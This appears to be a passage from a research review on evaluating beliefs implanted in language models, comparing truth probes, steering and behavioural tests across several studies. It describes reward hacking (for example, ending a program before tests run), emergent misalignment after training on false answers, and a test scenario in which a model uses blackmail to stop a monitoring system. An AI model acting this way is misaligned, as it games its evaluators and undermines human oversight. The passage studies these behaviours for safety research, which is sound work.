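| Fact | Class | Truth-probe score | Steering score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plausible | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 2 | Plausible | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 3 | Plausible | 0.90 | 0.70 |
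| 4 | Plausible | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 5 | Egregious | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 6 | Egregious | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 7 | Egregious | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 8 | Egregious | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The two scores have a correlation of 0.91 across all eight facts, but exactly zero within each class. If a researcher knows that a fact is plausible, its truth-probe score adds no information about how it will respond to steering.

The real confound could be almost as strong, because Slocum and colleagues found an r² near 0.6 between prior plausibility and implant success. If plausibility explained 60% of the variation in each of two tests that had nothing else in common, the tests would still correlate at √0.6 × √0.6, or 0.6. The r² values come from a curved fit, so this is only a rough guide.

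A partial correlation removes the part that plausibility explains. For tests *x* and *y* and plausibility *z*, it is

(*r*_xy − *r*_xz *r*_yz) / √((1 − *r*_xz²)(1 − *r*_yz²))

If the two tests correlated at 0.75, and each had an r² of 0.6 with plausibility, their partial correlation controlling for plausibility would be (0.75 − 0.60)/0.40, or about 0.38. With the 24 false facts that Slocum and colleagues used, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.04 to 0.68, so even a raw correlation of 0.75 wouldn't clearly show that the tests agree beyond what plausibility explains.

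This correction can also remove too much. If models believe plausible implants more deeply, some of the correlation that plausibility explains is real agreement between the tests about belief. The corrected figure measures only whether the tests agree beyond what a researcher could have predicted from the claim itself.

Standard and adversarial probes agree on the most and least plausible facts and differ mainly on those in between, which fits a plausibility effect well. The two experiments used different models, so nobody can correlate their results fact by fact within one model.

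### Training a model on answers it disbelieves

*Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) compared three measures of belief in the same models. The paper studied emergent misalignment, in which training on harmful data in one narrow area makes a model behave badly in many others, and investigated whether false but harmless data could have the same effect.

The researchers had models write wrong answers to questions about arithmetic, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports, then rewrite each answer three times to make it more wrong. Another model rated the answers, and the researchers sorted them into five levels. Asked where to see the Eiffel Tower, a level 1 answer was Madrid, a level 3 answer was London, and a level 5 answer had the tower floating in the Gulf of Mexico. The researchers trained separate copies of Qwen3.6-27B on each level, with copies trained on correct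 answers as controls.

The model became more misaligned as the training answers became more incorrect. In mathematics, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% to over 60%, with little loss of general ability. Across the four subjects, the original model's belief in the training answers also correlated with later misalignment, with an absolute correlation above 0.8 on one set of test questions and above 0.7 on another.

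To test the trained models' beliefs, the researchers asked them new questions on the same subjects. The models wrote answers that were about as wrong as their training data. But when they had to choose between the true answer and one wrong answer from each level of wrongness, their probabilities still favoured the true answer. A third test used a truth probe, which before training had separated the most wrong answers from the truth most easily. After training, the more wrong the answers a model had been trained on, the harder it was for the probe to separate answers of that level from the truth.

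Depending on the measure, a researcher could therefore conclude that the same model had accepted the falsehoods, rejected them or become unable to tell true from false. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues describe this disagreement as internal inconsistency and suggest that it causes the misalignment. Only the truth probe reads the activations, so the disagreement is between one internal measure and two output measures, not among internal criteria.

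### Surviving belief in the true fact

The same researchers then changed one fact at a time, which is closer to an ordinary implant. They started with 20 facts from Wikipedia's current events portal and kept the 12 for which the original model clearly represented the true version as true. The other eight were all events after the model's training cutoff, so the model had no old belief for training to replace.

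The researchers trained the model on each false fact in two ways. In the instructed version, a system prompt told the model to answer questions on the topic incorrectly, using a stated falsehood, such as that Remain won the United Kingdom's 2016 referendum. In the immersive version, the prompt described a world in which Remain had won and what followed, and told the model that it knew this to be true. The researchers collected answers written under each prompt, then trained the model on the questions and answers without the prompts. Some questions involved the fact only indirectly, such as whether a phone plan with EU roaming would work on a trip from London to Paris.

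They used a truth probe to measure what they call surviving belief in the true fact:

(mean probe score of true statements − mean probe score of implanted statements) / *s*

where *s* is the standard deviation of the probe's scores on unrelated prompts. For example, suppose true statements about the referendum average 1.8 after training, the implanted ones average 0.6, and *s* is 0.8. Surviving belief is then 1.5, and the model still represents the true outcome as more true. If the averages were 0.7 and 1.1, surviving belief would be −0.5, and the false outcome would have taken its place.

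All the models trained on the instructed version asserted their false facts, but the amount of surviving belief varied. Models with more surviving belief were more misaligned, with a correlation of 0.96 on one set of questions and 0.77 on the other. With only 12 facts, the 95% interval around 0.77 runs from roughly 0.35 to 0.93. The exception was the model trained on a fact about Pluto, which was more misaligned than its surviving belief predicted. In a later analysis, the researchers left Pluto out and again reported 0.96 for the instructed version, so the original 0.96 may leave it out too.

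The correlation across facts could come from differences in how firmly a model held each true fact before training, since a firmer initial belief could increase both surviving belief and misalignment. Comparing the two versions of the same fact avoids this problem. The immersive version produced less misalignment for all 12 facts on one set of questions and for 11 of the 12 on the other, and it left most models with surviving belief below zero.

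Surviving belief doesn't explain the whole difference, because models trained on the immersive version were less misaligned even at the same level of surviving belief. The wording of the answers may also have contributed. A classifier that only counted words could tell the two datasets apart 89% of the time, though its accuracy fell to about 60% on a fact it hadn't been trained on.

These results are good evidence that the truth probe detects something that affects how models behave. The probe predicted fairly well which models would behave worse on the misalignment questions, even though the models gave the same false answers and the questions were unrelated to the facts. A probe that detected only wording would be unlikely to do this.

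The results for these 12 facts are not evidence that internal criteria agree, because the truth probe was the only internal measure of belief. Misalignment is a possible consequence of a model's beliefs, but it doesn't measure how the model represents a fact. Tests of location or steering might have given different results for the same facts. The training also used questions and answers rather than synthetic documents, so the relationship may not hold for SDF.

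The direction of the relationship also differed between the two experiments. With single facts, misalignment was highest where the probe still clearly separated truth from falsehood, but with the graded answers it was highest where the probe separated them least clearly. Training on many absurd answers may have disturbed the truth direction, in which case the probe would no longer have been measuring belief, but the experiments don't test this explanation.

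### A belief that did not prevent misalignment

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, used SDF to implant an opinion about reward hacking that they hoped would affect later training. A model reward hacks when it gets a high score by exploiting flaws in how a task is graded, for example by ending a program before any tests run. Models that learn to do this can become broadly misaligned. One known remedy, inoculation prompting, is to tell the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable in this case. The model still learns to hack but doesn't become broadly misaligned.

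A model that already believed reward hacking was a useful way for developers to find and patch flaws might not need the prompt. The researchers therefore trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking this way. They then used reinforcement learning on coding problems with incorrect tests, which the model could pass only by cheating.

The implant looked successful before the reinforcement learning. Jose and Stastny ran eleven evaluations, most of them adapted from Slocum and colleagues. They asked the model for its opinion of reward hacking, set tasks in which the belief mattered indirectly, had another model argue against the belief, and asked the model to judge examples of its own hacking. The model with the implant was clearly more favourable to reward hacking than the original model in all these areas.

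But the belief didn't prevent misalignment. On a combined score where higher is worse, the four runs that started from the implanted model ended between 0.37 and 0.55. The five runs that started from the original model with no remedy ended between 0.25 and 0.36. Runs with inoculation prompts scored close to models that had never learned to hack.

Some of the difference was present before reinforcement learning. In one scenario, where the model could use blackmail to stop the introduction of a monitoring system, SDF alone raised the rate of bad behaviour from about 0 to about 0.9. With this scenario excluded, reward hacking raised the implanted model's average score from 0.298 to 0.432, and the original model's from 0.265 to 0.298. The implant therefore seems to have made the later training more harmful.

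None of the eleven belief evaluations had predicted this. The experiment shows that a model can pass most of the usual behavioural tests without the implanted belief having the effect that researchers expected. Because all eleven evaluations were behavioural, it doesn't show whether a truth probe or any other internal criterion would have done better.

Jose and Stastny suggest that SDF can add an association more easily than it can remove one. To test this, they trained the model on about 19,000 documents claiming that reward hackers tend to judge actions by their consequences. After the same reinforcement learning, the model reasoned this way about moral questions much more often. Reward hacking had no such effect on the original model, so the documents had created a new link. The link between reward hacking and bad behaviour, which probably came from pretraining, survived.

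This resembles the pattern for facts, where events after the knowledge cutoff are easier to implant than claims that contradict existing knowledge. But the failure doesn't prove that the model lacked the belief. It may have sincerely approved of reward hacking while the documents also strengthened the association between reward hacking and misalignment, which is the researchers' preferred explanation for the higher scores. The belief was also a value judgement, and ordinary facts could behave differently. The researchers tested it in only one model and one training environment.

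### What researchers have compared so far

The table gathers the main agreements and disagreements, including some that involve behaviour or natural facts.

| Measures compared | Facts or data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Standard and adversarial probes | SDF facts, in different models | Similar for the most and least plausible facts, different for most subtle ones |
| Truth probe and resistance to challenge | Prompted facts | Disagree: the probe accepts facts that the model soon abandons |
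| Truth probe and resistance to challenge | SDF facts | Mostly agree, though plausibility could explain it |
| Jacobian lens and resistance to push-back | Facts in a marked slot in the prompt | Disagree: few words for falsity, but weaker resistance than with ordinary SDF |
| Recall and two-step reasoning | Facts from question-and-answer training | Disagree: near-perfect recall, little use |
| Location and separability by a linear probe | ROME edits | Disagree: edits in the usual layers remain easy to separate |
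| Truth probe and steering | Natural facts | Agree in some experiments and disagree in others |
| Written answers, multiple-choice probabilities and truth probe | Answers of graded wrongness | All three differ |
| Truth probe and later misalignment | 12 single false facts | Strongly correlated |
| Behavioural belief tests and later misalignment | Approval of reward hacking | The tests did not predict the outcome |

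Some of the disagreements are less clear than they look. For example, steering had little effect in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, but in one condition 0% of the model's answers were truthful before steering, so the experiment could only have detected an increase in truthful answers. This limit may explain part of the apparent disagreement.

The next table covers all 15 pairs of the six main criteria. "None" means there appears to be no published comparison on implanted facts.

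| | Truth probe | Adversarial probe | Location | Feature overlap | Similarity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Adversarial probe** | Different models | | | | |
| **Location** | None | Edited facts, location set by design | | | |
| **Feature overlap** | None | Same model, but overlap not measured | None | | |
| **Similarity score** | None | None | None | None | |
| **Steering** | None (natural facts only) | None | None | None | None |

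Twelve of the 15 pairs of criteria have not been compared on implants, and the other three have been compared only partially. The features that Slocum and colleagues matched to their adversarial probe need a further check, because they may not be the ones the model uses when it answers questions about an implant. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), which studies signals other than implanted facts, examines whether the features most closely aligned with a probe direction are the ones through which that direction affects behaviour. It recommends testing this by intervening on the features.

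No published study appears to have measured three or more of the six criteria on the same implanted facts. Slocum and colleagues used several internal methods, but spread them across three models. Their steering experiment, on a small Qwen model, used the difference left by fine-tuning, so it measured that trace rather than belief. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski and colleagues applied several methods to the same models, but all of them measured how easily an auditor could read a quirk. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, this is one trait measured by several methods, with no second trait for comparison.

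### How a joint study could work

A study of all six criteria would need about 50 facts, more than most experiments have used, to have an 80% chance of detecting a partial correlation of 0.38. Generating the documents would be fairly cheap. Slocum and colleagues put the cost at about $80 per fact with Claude 3.5 Haiku, or $16 with GPT-4.1 Nano, so 50 facts would cost about $4,000 or $800 before training and testing.

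The facts should also cover a range of plausibility within each class, and some should be true. Researchers could compare beliefs of different depth without changing the fact by varying the training documents. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied how many different prompts were used to generate them. Models trained on paraphrases of a single description answered direct questions about as well as those trained on varied documents, but they applied the fact much less in indirect tasks.

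Training both kinds of model on the same 50 facts would give pairs with equal plausibility and similar direct answers but different depths of belief. A criterion that measures depth should score the model trained on varied documents higher. If a truth probe did this and a similarity score didn't, researchers would have a reason to trust the probe more, which they couldn't get from a correlation across facts alone. They would still need to measure the trace in both models, because varied documents might also leave a weaker trace.
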